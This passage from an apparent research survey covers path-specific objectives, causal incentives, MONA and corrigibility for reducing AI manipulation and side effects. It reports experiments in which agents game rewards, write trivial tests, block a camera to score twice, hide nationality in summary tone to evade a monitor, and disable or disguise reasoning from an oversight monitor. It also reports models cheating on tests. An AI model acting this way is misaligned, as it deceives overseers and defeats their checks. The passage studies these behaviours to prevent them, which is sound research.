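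They place the 2022 path-specific objective in another category, where the agent satisfies the preferences people would have had without it. This avoids freezing anyone's preferences, but the agent gets no credit for helping people develop better ones than they would have reached alone. It can also lead an agent to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it, and he would hate the life if he tried it. Without the agent he would go on wanting to be a poet, so the agent scores well by encouraging him, and he ends up unhappy as a poet.

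### The barging game

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short route gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which gives no reward itself but clears the path. The person's position is the delicate state.

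An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, for a reward of 10. The path-specific agent plans as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does. It therefore expects the short way to remain blocked even if it pushes the person, so it takes the long way for a reward of 1.

In this game the designers could have penalized pushing. With a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent would score 10 − 11 = −1 and the path-specific agent would still score 1. Farquhar and colleagues use this corrected score only for evaluation, not for training. They intend the method for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

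In another version, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes pushes the person by accident and then deliberately takes the short way, since the person is already in the river. The average reward rises to 1.43, and the corrected score is 0.9. The difference of 0.53 implies that the agent pushed the person in about one game in twenty. An agent that always took the long way, even after an accident, would have a corrected score of only about 0.5.

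The agent can adapt because its default is the person's current position, updated at each step. If the designers had fixed the default at the person's starting position for the whole game, the agent would have kept treating the short way as blocked. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. But the agent has no incentive to help the person out of the river, because the objective only removes its incentive to put them there.

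### The recommender simulation

The larger experiment uses a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A small neural network picks articles and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal, so they visit more often. All users become more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate state and loyalty as robust, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good.

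The simulation trains a population of these networks in parallel. Every 10 steps, it replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. This selection favours networks that steer users towards predictable tastes, because predictable users produce more clicks later. The path-specific versions change only the selection score, computing it with default interests instead of the users' actual ones.

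Farquhar and colleagues tried all three defaults: the interests that would have developed under random recommendations, a rule in which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at each step, and the users' starting interests. They used 100 random seeds. All three defaults slowed the drift in interests compared with ordinary training, and the random-recommendation default worked slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

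They also tested an earlier remedy, which moves each network to a different group of users at every step so that it cannot benefit from its own influence. Drift was slower than with the path-specific versions at first, but eventually faster. The swapping also made the networks more accurate, and a more accurate network shows users more of what they already like.

The path-specific versions did not stop the drift. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because simulated users become more interested in anything they see. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it.

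The experiment supports the claim about incentives, but under favourable conditions. The designers had written the rules for how interests changed, so they could compute the default interests exactly. A company would have to estimate how real people's opinions would have developed without its recommendations.

### When the forbidden path is the only useful one

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies path-specific objectives to two signalling games. In one, a war game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. An attacker sees only whether the defender holds its ground or retreats. The defender gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for holding if strong or retreating if weak.

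The defender does best by always holding its ground, because the attacker then leaves even a weak defender alone. This policy's average payoff is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. An honest defender retreats when weak and is attacked, so its average payoff is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Sahbane and colleagues removed the path from the defender's action to the attacker's decision. The defender's choice then affected only the payoff for a suitable action, and the defender learned to be honest.

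In the other game, a player sees a hidden number and sends a signal to someone who is betting on the number. The player usually gains when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. The signal affects the player's score only by influencing the bet, so when Sahbane and colleagues removed that path, every signal scored the same and the player learned nothing.

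The path-specific method was compared with shielding, in which a checker tests each new policy for deception and rejects those that fail. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, but it needed a formal definition of deception, a safe policy to start from and a check of every possible situation in the game, which would be impractical in a large environment. The path-specific method needs no test for deception, but it also removes any reward for teaching, persuading or coordinating with people, because a single arrow in the causal diagram carries both honest and deceptive signals.

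### Cutting off later rewards instead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to increase its reward. An agent may use one step to set up a trick that brings unearned reward at a later step, and its human overseers may not notice. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the agent without giving it credit for later rewards. Instead, each action earns its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future.

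The 2025 paper has the same lead author as the 2022 paper and cites it, but its method does not compute a path-specific effect. It uses causal influence diagrams, and its main theorem is that a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive on the current state, the current reward and the approval score, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has this incentive on all of them. With MONA, designers no longer need to say which parts of the world are delicate or simulate a default, but the agent can learn long-term plans only to the extent that the overseer can recognize their value. For example, it would get little approval for a move that every expert considers a blunder but that later proves brilliant.

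Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the coding step easy. The MONA-trained model got a lower reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In another setting, a language model summarized a loan application, then made a decision from that summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the constructed data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA-trained model did not learn to do this, and changing the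 stated nationality made little difference to its performance.

The agent used the trick again when approval depended on outcomes. The researchers let a frozen copy of a model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval score. The agent in training learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its summary. An approval score that depends on later outcomes restores the path that the designers meant to remove, which is the same failure the 2022 paper warned about when it required the default state not to depend on anything the action influences.

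Short-sighted training can also create incentives. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which brings clicks today but reduces trust later. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. In MONA, the overseer's approval has to account for the long-term effects that the training leaves out. The agent still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is.

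The remaining setting was a grid world where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent can score twice by blocking the camera first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the released results that the agent used this trick 91.5% of the time under ordinary training. Under MONA with a perfect overseer, the agent never used it and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

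Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. The best version also produced no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the failures to too little training, since this agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can barely push a box has not had much chance to learn to cheat.

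### Rewarding an agent as though it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) returns to the shutdown button, using a method close to a nested counterfactual to produce an agent that lets people correct its goal or shut it down. Hudson first lets the agent refuse a shutdown or other update without penalty, so it has no reason to put effort into preventing the request. The reward for each action is the value the agent predicts the action would have had if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting.

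Suppose the agent's original goal in Taylor's paperclip game is only to make paperclips. If the agent could refuse to shut down, making 10 paperclips would be worth 10 and destroying the button would be worth 9. Under Hudson's rule, the agent still receives 10 for making the paperclips when it accepts the shutdown, and a bonus makes accepting slightly better than refusing. It therefore makes the paperclips and lets people shut it down, without having to randomize.

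Hudson trained agents in two grid worlds. In one, an agent on its way to a target could encounter two kinds of shutdown signal and was supposed to obey only the authorized kind. The transformed reward usually produced this behaviour. Ordinary training, extra rewards for accepting updates, and forcing the agent to accept them every time almost never did.

Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. The models could pass a set of coding tests only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When told only to pass the tests, models that could disable the monitor did so 73.4% of the time. With the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1.0%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated on about 92% of the tasks, because the transformation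 changes how an agent responds to correction but not its original goal. Hudson expects that training language models directly on the transformed goal, rather than describing it in a prompt, would make the behaviour more robust.

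## Side effects that remain when the incentive is gone

In the recommender simulation, the networks selected with a path-specific objective still shifted their users' interests, even though they no longer gained anything by it. To describe such a case, we have to ask separately whether the agent gains by influencing something, whether it intends to influence it, and whether it actually does. Researchers have defined each of these formally using causal influence diagrams. The three answers are not all the same for the river bank in the irrigation example.

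### What an agent gains by influencing

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives an exact definition of the instrumental control incentive. Let X(d) be the value that a variable X would take if the agent made some other decision d. Now let the agent follow an optimal policy, and change nothing except X, which takes the value X(d). The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some such change makes a difference to its expected utility:

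E[U with X set to X(d)] ≠ E[U].

Both averages are conditional on what the agent has observed. Carey and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 as a control incentive and noted that it amounts to a non-zero natural indirect effect of the decision on utility through X.

The irrigation agent's utility is R = 4W, and its optimal policy is to run the pump. If the field had the water it gets with the pump off, utility would fall from 4 to 0, so the agent has an incentive to control the water. If the bank were as firm as it is with the pump off, utility would still be 4, so the agent has no incentive to control the bank's firmness.

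The causal diagram alone establishes the second conclusion, because such an incentive requires a directed path through the variable to a utility, and the bank's only arrow leads to the neighbours' damage. If there is a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the functions, which the diagram doesn't specify. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

The definition requires only that utility would differ, so it also covers influence that lowers the agent's utility. Suppose a loose bank drains some water away from the crops, so that R = 4W − L. Running the pump then yields 3, but it would yield 4 if the bank stayed firm. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the bank, but it would gain by keeping the bank firm.

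### What an agent intends

Intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing one action over another. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose that an effect was one of those reasons if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had the effect been guaranteed anyway.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a similar test with Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to receive the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it, even if he knows the fire will do so.

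The irrigation agent is in the same position as Bob. If the field were guaranteed to be wet, leaving the pump off would be worth 4, as much as running it, so the agent intends to water the field. If the bank were guaranteed to be loose, leaving the pump off would still be worth 0, so the agent does not intend to loosen the bank.

An agent can also have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Suppose river water seeps through the loose bank and feeds the crops, so that R = 4W + 2L and running the pump gives R = 6. With the pump off, R is 4 if only the water is guaranteed, 2 if only the loose bank is, and 6 if both are. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a smallest set of effects that passes the test and count everything in it as intended, which here means both the water and the loose bank.

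Whether an effect counts as intended depends on which alternatives one considers, much as a path-specific effect depends on the choice of default. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Daniel can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics or another that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. He values each school and clinic at 1, and either programme costs him 1 in overhead. He picks the first, which is worth 8 to him. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, the second would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so he would switch. Guaranteeing the schools alone is enough to change his choice, so by this test he apparently does not intend to help the clinics. Comparing his choice only with the default of doing nothing gives the sensible answer that he intends to help both.

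Ward and colleagues refine the test so that it applies to particular outcomes instead of whole variables. For example, a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who would certainly die without surgery, and the patient still dies. The surgeon intended to influence whether the patient lived, but it did not intend the death, because guaranteeing that the patient would die without surgery would not make withholding surgery more attractive.

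Carey adds a reverse version of the test, which checks whether the chosen policy would do as badly as the alternative if it lost its influence over the variable. Both versions have the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, a path from the decision through the variable to a utility, but they can give a different result from it in a particular model. For example, when the loose bank drains the field and lowers the agent's utility by 1, the agent has a control incentive on the bank but does not intend to loosen it.

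Intention in this sense also depends on the agent's own model of the world, which is hard to inspect in a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore propose testing for intention through behaviour, by bringing about the outcome in advance and seeing whether the agent acts differently. An agent trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin is normally at the far end of the level, kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so collecting the coin was not its reason for running there.

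The behavioural test can go wrong when an experimenter cannot fix an outcome without changing something else. OpenAI's GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It more likely refused because the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about, but a naive reading of the test would conclude that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user about explosives.

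### What an agent changes anyway

For effects that are neither useful nor intended, Carey defines an impact incentive. It compares a variable X under an optimal policy π with the same variable under a baseline policy π′, such as doing nothing. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy gives

δ(X under π, X under π′) > c

for some setting of the background variables, where δ is a measure of distance and c is a threshold. The irrigation agent's only optimal policy loosens a bank that would otherwise have stayed firm, so there is an impact incentive on the bank.

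The graphical test for an impact incentive is weaker than the one for control and intention. The variable and some utility must both be downstream of the decision, but the variable need not be on a path to the utility. The agent cannot change a variable that is not downstream of its decision. If no utility is downstream, all policies, including the baseline, are equally good, so the agent has no incentive to depart from the baseline. The bank and the crops are both downstream of the pump, so the diagram permits an impact incentive on the bank.

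| Question about the bank when R = 4W | Test on the diagram | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent gain or lose through it? | Path from the pump through the bank to the crops | No |
| Does the agent intend to loosen it? | The same path | No |
| Does every optimal policy change it? | Bank and crops both downstream of the pump | Yes |

An agent with no impact incentive may still damage the bank. If a quiet pump were available at no extra cost, one optimal policy would leave the bank firm, so there would be no impact incentive. But the agent would have no reason to prefer the quiet pump and might choose the noisy one.

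Whether an effect counts as a side effect can also depend on which parts of a system the modeller treats as the agent. Carey's example is a system that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is the agent and reward is its utility, it has an incentive to control the future states that bring reward. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is the estimate, which depends only on the current state and the action, so its influence on future states is a side effect. The system behaves identically under both descriptions, and in either case its influence on the future may be finely tuned to earn reward.

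### What a path-specific objective leaves behind

The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues changes nothing when R = 4W, but it makes a difference when seepage through the bank feeds the crops and R = 4W + 2L. Suppose the designers treat the bank as delicate state, and the agent can also rent a quiet pump for 0.5.

An ordinary agent scores 6 with the noisy pump and 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 with the quiet one, so it runs the noisy pump. The path-specific objective holds the bank at its default value, firm, so the noisy pump scores only 4. The diagram the agent now optimizes has no path through the bank to the score, so the agent no longer has an incentive to control the bank or an intention to loosen it. But 4 is still more than 3.5, so the agent still runs the noisy pump and loosens the bank.

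The objective can make a side effect more likely. In the earlier case where a loose bank drains the field, with R = 4W − L, an ordinary agent earns 3 with the noisy pump and 3.5 with the quiet one, so it rents the quiet pump. Cutting the path holds the bank at its default when the agent scores each pump, so the agent no longer has a reason to protect the bank. The noisy pump now scores 4, and the agent chooses it instead.

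Users' loss of trust after seeing clickbait is one such side effect. Carroll and colleagues work out a recommender's best policy under each of eight objectives. If the recommender plans ahead using people's actual reactions, it serves ordinary news until the final step, because disillusioned users yield less reward. Under the objective that Carroll and colleagues consider most similar to the path-specific one, the best policy is to serve clickbait every time, because lost trust doesn't affect the score.

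### Stability

These remaining side effects are acceptable only if the delicate state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

They also draw a parallel with computer security. Making users type out a full command before they delete a code repository prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, whereas requiring a secret password guards against both. Path-specific objectives suit systems like the first, which are hard to damage by accident but easy to damage on purpose.

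Proving that a state is stable is much harder than proving it unstable, which takes only one harmful example. Delicate state is by assumption easy to harm deliberately, so some sequence of actions harms it, and an agent pursuing something else might happen to take those actions. Stability can therefore hold only for some range of behaviour, and Farquhar and colleagues describe it as an empirical question and a matter of degree. They suggest that stability may be a reasonable assumption for a reward program isolated from the rest of the system, or for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides.

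I think political preferences are the weaker example. Farquhar and colleagues describe how the assumption could fail, since the content a user finds most interesting, given his current views, might also radicalize him. A recommender that optimizes only for his interest would then reliably radicalize him. Its pressure would not cancel out, as pressures from many sides may, because it keeps finding the same kind of content.

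For the same reason, testing with random actions is not enough. Suppose the river bank loosens only when the pump runs at full power. An agent that picks settings at random will rarely damage the bank, so the bank will look stable. An agent that maximizes water output will run the pump at full power every time. The risk depends on whether the actions that earn the most reward also tend to do the harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest studying this through the statistical dependence between the delicate state and the utility, an idea they take from Armstrong and Gorman.

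### The case for counting accidental influence

Carroll and colleagues count a policy as influencing a person's preferences if it changes the probability distribution over how those preferences develop over time, compared with the system doing nothing, whatever the agent's reasons. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person's preferences.

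This is close to an impact incentive on preferences with inaction as the baseline, but Carey compares values case by case, while Carroll and colleagues compare distributions. Suppose chance would lead half of a group of similar users towards sport and the other half towards politics. A system that swapped the two halves would change every user's preferences but not the distribution, so the swap would count as a change only under Carey's definition.

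To show why accidental influence should count, Carroll and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded only for being unpredictable. Its best policy is to act at random, and nothing in its training refers to anyone's preferences. Random actions might still shift those preferences in a consistent direction compared with inaction. The agent has no instrumental control incentive, but more successful training would make such a shift more certain, so Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive for influence.

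They point out that research on removing incentives, including the work on path-specific objectives, assumes that accidental effects are generally more innocuous than deliberate ones. That is plausible for a state that is hard to change by accident. But the broader definition is more useful to anyone deciding whether to release a system, because a person whose views have become more extreme is no better off if the system didn't intend the change.

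Measuring all influence is easier to defend than forbidding it. One of the eight objectives is to satisfy people's current preferences without changing how those preferences would naturally develop. In most of the examples, the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing. Another objective permits influence if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences they could come to hold. This could allow some education or therapy, but in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories it again allows only inaction.

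### A penalty on excluded paths

Designers who want to prevent accidental damage have to give the agent a reason to avoid it. They could subtract the effects that run along excluded paths from the reward:

J(a) = E[R under do(a)] − β · PSE(a, ā; D).

Here D is a measure of change or damage, PSE is the path-specific effect on D along the excluded paths relative to the default action ā, and β is the penalty's weight. The path-restricted measure of harm in *Counterfactual harm* could supply such a term. The reasoning below applies this formula to invented numbers, not experimental evidence.

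An ordinary impact penalty covers every path from the action to the change it measures. Carey points out that, among policies with equal utility, the penalty favours the one that causes the least change.

The table uses the earlier version in which seepage feeds the crops, with R = 4W + 2L. Damage is 2W + 3L, and a quiet pump costs 0.5. The bank path is excluded, and both penalties have a weight of 1.

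| What the agent maximizes | Noisy pump | Quiet pump | Pump off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 6 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Path-specific objective | 4 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Reward minus all damage | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Reward minus damage through the bank | 3 | 3.5 | 0 |

The agent rents the quiet pump under either penalty, but not under the path-specific objective. But the ordinary penalty still discourages the task itself. If the water added only 2 to the crops instead of 4, the agent would let the field go dry under the ordinary penalty but not under the path penalty.

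A path penalty also removes the incentive to put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. If the path from the rescue to the intact vase is a task path, the intact vase carries no penalty.

Like the ordinary penalty, a path penalty rewards the agent for preventing change in the protected variable. In Carey's terms, this is an instrumental control incentive on that variable. The incentive is desirable for a river bank, which the agent should protect, but may be undesirable for a person's opinions.

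Carey recommends a path-specific objective if designers worry about deliberate manipulation but are content for users to discover new interests. If they know how the variable ought to behave and want to prevent any drift, whoever causes it, Carey recommends an impact penalty. Such a penalty might lead a recommender to suppress extremist material from politically motivated creators. In my view, a path penalty is for the narrower case where designers can measure the damage and want to stop the agent from causing it in some ways but not others.

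### Harm along a task path and harm that comes later

A path penalty can lead the agent to choose an action that does harm through a task path, as in the irrigation gate example. The pump scores 4 − 3β and the gate scores 4, because all 6 units of the gate's damage occur through the water, which the penalty exempts. Under an ordinary penalty with weight λ, the pump scores 4 − 5λ and the gate scores 4 − 6λ, so the pump always scores higher.

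A compromise would be to penalize damage along the task path at a lower rate, γ. The pump then scores 4 − 3β − 2γ and the gate scores 4 − 6γ, so the agent prefers the pump only if γ is more than three-quarters of β. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, for example, the pump scores 1.2 and the gate scores 1. But the penalty then treats the two paths almost alike, which removes most of the benefit of labelling them. Exempting only the damage that the task needs would preserve more of that benefit.

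Damage that appears after the task has ended causes a different problem. Suppose the loosened bank holds all summer and collapses in winter, after the agent has finished watering. If the designers measure damage when the task ends, neither penalty counts the collapse, so the agent uses the noisy pump. It would also prefer a method that does damage after the task ends to one that does the same damage during it.

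The designers could penalize the loosened bank itself, which they can observe at the end of the task, but only if they already know that loose banks collapse. Otherwise they would have to simulate both the agent's action and the default into the winter, and assume a policy for what the agent does in the meantime.

Over such a long period, path labels have an advantage because they can exempt a cured patient's later life while still counting a slow poison in the medicine. They cannot separate out slow harm on the task path itself, such as salt that builds up over ten years of irrigation. Forecasts also become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

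### Labelling variables instead of paths

A simpler design sorts the variables and needs no causal graph. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, apply it to agents that practise reusable skills before anyone gives them a task. Each skill has one or more target variables, and a change to any other variable is a side effect. While practising, the agent receives

(reward for controlling the target variables) − (penalty for changes to the others).

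The penalty compares the state at the end of a skill with the state at its start. The agents learned to fetch an object and then return to where they started, because their own position was one of the variables they were not supposed to change.

Colaço Carr and colleagues added this reward to three existing skill-discovery methods and tested them in small grid worlds with four to six variables. In one world, which had a tool to collect in each of four rooms, they measured how many different states the agents could reach by chaining skills together. On this measure, focused skills improved the three methods by factors of 5.3, 2.7 and 3.0. An agent that can pick up one tool without disturbing anything else can combine its skills more freely, so avoiding side effects also made the agents more capable.

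The other two worlds tested side effects directly. In one, agents had to gather resources without trampling plants. In the other, they had to fetch treasure from a patch of mud and leave fewer than five muddy cells behind. Only the agents with focused skills completed the mud task, and only with the penalty. A very strong penalty reduced performance slightly.

The researchers then removed the plants and the muddy trail from the reward for the final task. Agents with focused skills still avoided the damage, because the penalty had shaped those skills before the task existed. Agents with other skills earned the simplified reward in ways that undermined the real goal. The evidence comes from very small worlds, though, and the designers had already included the plants and the muddy cells among the variables.

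DUSDi, an earlier method by Hu and colleagues, tries to focus skills by making the other variables statistically independent of the choice of skill. Colaço Carr and colleagues explain why this can fail with the example of a robot arm beside a cup of coffee. If every skill knocks the cup over, the state of the cup carries no information about which skill the arm used, so the method has nothing to correct. It compares the skills only with one another, not with a case where the cup stays upright. In the plant and mud worlds, DUSDi's agents did trample plants and track mud.

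Focused skills use the starting state as their baseline, which brings back the sushi conveyor belt problem, where an agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. Variable labels also cannot separate damage the task requires from damage it does not. In the mud world, nobody can reach the treasure without getting muddy, but the penalty treats that mud the same as avoidable mud. If the designers of the irrigation agent labelled the field water a target and the neighbours' damage a non-target, the agent would be penalised for all 5 units, including the 2 that come from watering the field.

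However, labelling the damage variable covers every route to damage, including routes that nobody has drawn and routes that run through the task. With a penalty on that variable, the agent loses 6 by using the gate and 5 by using the pump, so it has no reason to flood the field to spare the bank.

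## Estimating path-specific effects for an agent

The functions in the irrigation example are known, so computing a path-specific effect takes only simple arithmetic. Designers of a real agent would usually have only records of what happened after each action, and perhaps the chance to run experiments. They would therefore face the problem of identification, which is showing how to compute a causal quantity from a given kind of data under stated assumptions. A total effect is often easy to identify by choosing actions at random and comparing the average outcomes. But many path-specific effects depend on facts that no experiment can reveal.

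### Why one experiment cannot show both worlds

The direct effect of the headache-causing drug depends on how a patient would fare if he took the drug but only as much aspirin as he would have taken without it. In a trial, we can't observe how much aspirin a patient on the drug would have taken without it. We can observe that amount for a patient who doesn't get the drug, but not how the drug would have worked for him. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, call such quantities "cross-world" because they combine the results of two actions that nobody can take at once.

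Experimenters could also assign the aspirin at random to learn how often the drug works at each dose of aspirin, but this would override the patients' own habits. In the earlier example, 20% of patients recover without the drug. With the drug, 40% recover if they take no aspirin and 70% if they do. When they are not on the drug, 30% of patients take aspirin, but the experiments would not identify which patients these are. The same experimental results could therefore occur with a direct effect as low as −10 percentage points, if the drug would cure those patients only when they avoid aspirin, or as high as 50 points, if it would cure them only in combination with aspirin.

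The earlier answer of 29 points assumed that aspirin habits have nothing to do with how well the drug works. Stated exactly, the assumption is that, for every amount of aspirin m,

Y(a, m) is independent of M(ā).

This is cross-world independence. If it holds, and nothing confounds the drug, the aspirin and recovery, then

P(Y(a, M(ā)) = y) = Σₘ P(Y = y | a, m) · P(M = m | ā),

and researchers can estimate both factors on the right from ordinary data.

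A structural causal model with independent background variables implies this assumption, because M(ā) varies only with the background variable for aspirin and Y(a, m) varies only with the one for recovery. However, Miles (2022) points out in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that investigators can neither refute the assumption with data nor make it true by design. Randomizing the mediator would not help, because it would hide the action's influence on the mediator, which is part of what they want to measure.

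Measuring common causes makes the assumption more plausible. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss a trial in which researchers invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet. The workshops might reduce depression partly by helping people find work. People who were less depressed at the start may be more likely both to find work and to feel well later, so the analysis should compare people with similar initial depression. Adjusting in this way works only for common causes that the workshops do not influence. The workshops may also build confidence, which helps people find work and improves their mood directly. Adjusting for confidence would remove part of the effect that runs through work, but otherwise confidence would remain an uncontrolled common cause of work and mood.

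### Recanting witnesses

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) derives a graphical condition that covers this case. A variable that the action directly influences is a recanting witness if a chosen path and an unchosen path both go from the action to this variable and then on to the outcome. If there are no hidden common causes and the background variables are independent, the path-specific effect is identifiable exactly when the graph has no recanting witness. The name refers to a witness who makes a statement for the chosen path and retracts it for the other. Farquhar and colleagues print the condition backwards, with the absence of a witness as the problem, but they apply it correctly.

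Suppose a recommender shows a user a political post instead of the default cooking post. The post may change the user's interest in politics. Interested users share political articles, so their friends become interested too. The user clicks on a later political post only if both the user and the friends are interested. The designers want to know how the first post affects clicks through the friends alone:

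post → interest → friends → click.

The user's interest also affects clicks directly, so it is a recanting witness. The friends must respond to the interest the user has after the political post, while the user must click according to the interest they would have had after the cooking post.

Suppose the data show that half of the users are interested in politics after either post, and that users always share their friends' interest. There are at least two explanations:

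- The post changes nobody. The effect through the friends is then 0.
- The post reverses everyone's interest, winning over some users and putting off the rest. If only the friends respond to the change, users and friends never agree, so nobody clicks. The effect is −50 percentage points.

An experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because it would have to show the same user both only the political post and only the cooking post. We can still identify the combined effect along both paths, which is 0 under either explanation.

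Whether an effect is identifiable therefore depends on how designers label the paths. When water seeps from the field into the river bank, the field is a witness if the designers exempt the water's direct damage but penalize the seepage. If they exempt both or penalize both, there is no conflict. They can also identify the damage from vibration, because that path does not run through the field.

Hidden common causes can create a similar conflict between two variables. If an unmeasured drought dries the field and hardens the bank, the designers generally cannot separate the water path from the vibration path using data, even if they randomize the pump and know its total effect. An extra measurement sometimes solves this. In the drug example, some unmeasured trait might affect both aspirin use and recovery. Researchers can use headaches as the mediator instead of aspirin if the drug changes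 aspirin use only by causing headaches, headaches affect recovery only through aspirin, and the trait does not affect headaches.

### Why the state becomes a witness

When an agent acts over many steps, recanting witnesses arise almost immediately. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective counts reward that comes through the robust state and excludes reward that comes through the delicate state. At the first step, the action influences both states, and neither has yet influenced the other. By the next step, the robust state has begun to influence the delicate one.

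For example, a good post today may make a user more loyal, so that he returns tomorrow. The designers want to count the clicks his return brings. But returning also exposes him to more posts, which change his interests, and the designers want to exclude clicks that result from that change. The objective therefore depends on what a user would click if he returned because of the post but had the interests he would have had without returning. The robust state after the first action is a witness, and Farquhar and colleagues conclude that experiments can identify these effects only over a single time step.

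Even an inaccurate estimate of the delicate state's default value can remove the agent's incentive to influence that state, as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's actions. A penalty for damage along particular paths needs a more accurate estimate, because any error in the estimated effect carries over into the penalty.

### Simulators and models of users

A simulator with known mechanisms avoids the identification problem. Its designers can save the random draws and reuse them for each action to see how the same user would respond to each one. In the political post example, the program contains a rule for how posts change interests, so the effect through the friends has a definite value.

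The answer's accuracy depends on that rule. If designers fit a simulator to data from real users, a version in which the post changes nobody and a version in which it reverses everyone may fit equally well. Either version would produce a precise number, but the data would not determine that number.

Designers also have to estimate preferences, which they can't observe. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) infers them from users' choices. The method assumes a known choice model, which gives the probability that a user with particular preferences will pick each item from a list. A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from their past lists and choices. The choice model converts these preferences into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network so that its predictions match users' actual choices.

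To forecast the effects of a new recommender, Carroll and colleagues have it produce a list, then they sample the simulated user's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat. They forecast "natural" preferences in the same way, using a recommender that picks items at random to approximate having no recommender. The forecasts depend on the training data, and histories under a new recommender may look unlike anything in it, so they hope that companies have records from many different recommenders.

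They then value the items each user would choose under the new recommender, once by the preferences the user would have by then and once by the natural ones. A large gap between the two values is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove manipulation, because people can also change in harmless ways that the random recommender would not produce.

In simulations, the learned model predicted preferences almost as well as a model given the true rules. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards the same preferences, and a short-sighted one did so less strongly. On the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender penalized for shifting preferences. These results show that the method can work when the choice model is right, but with real users, nobody has the true preferences to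 check against.

### When two changes always occur together

Armstrong and Gorman raised a separate objection in 2021, which applies even to a single decision. In their example, a mobile game chooses a new player's first opponent to increase spending on weapons. A player who loses to a strong opponent with an expensive weapon may conclude that he lost because of the weapon and buy one. To remove the incentive for this trick, the designers score each opponent by what the player would buy if he kept his original ranking of the weapons.

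This works if the choice is between a longsword and a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. The player learns the same skills from either opponent, and only his ranking of the weapons differs. With his original ranking he would buy the cheaper sword, so the opponent with the flashy sword has no advantage.

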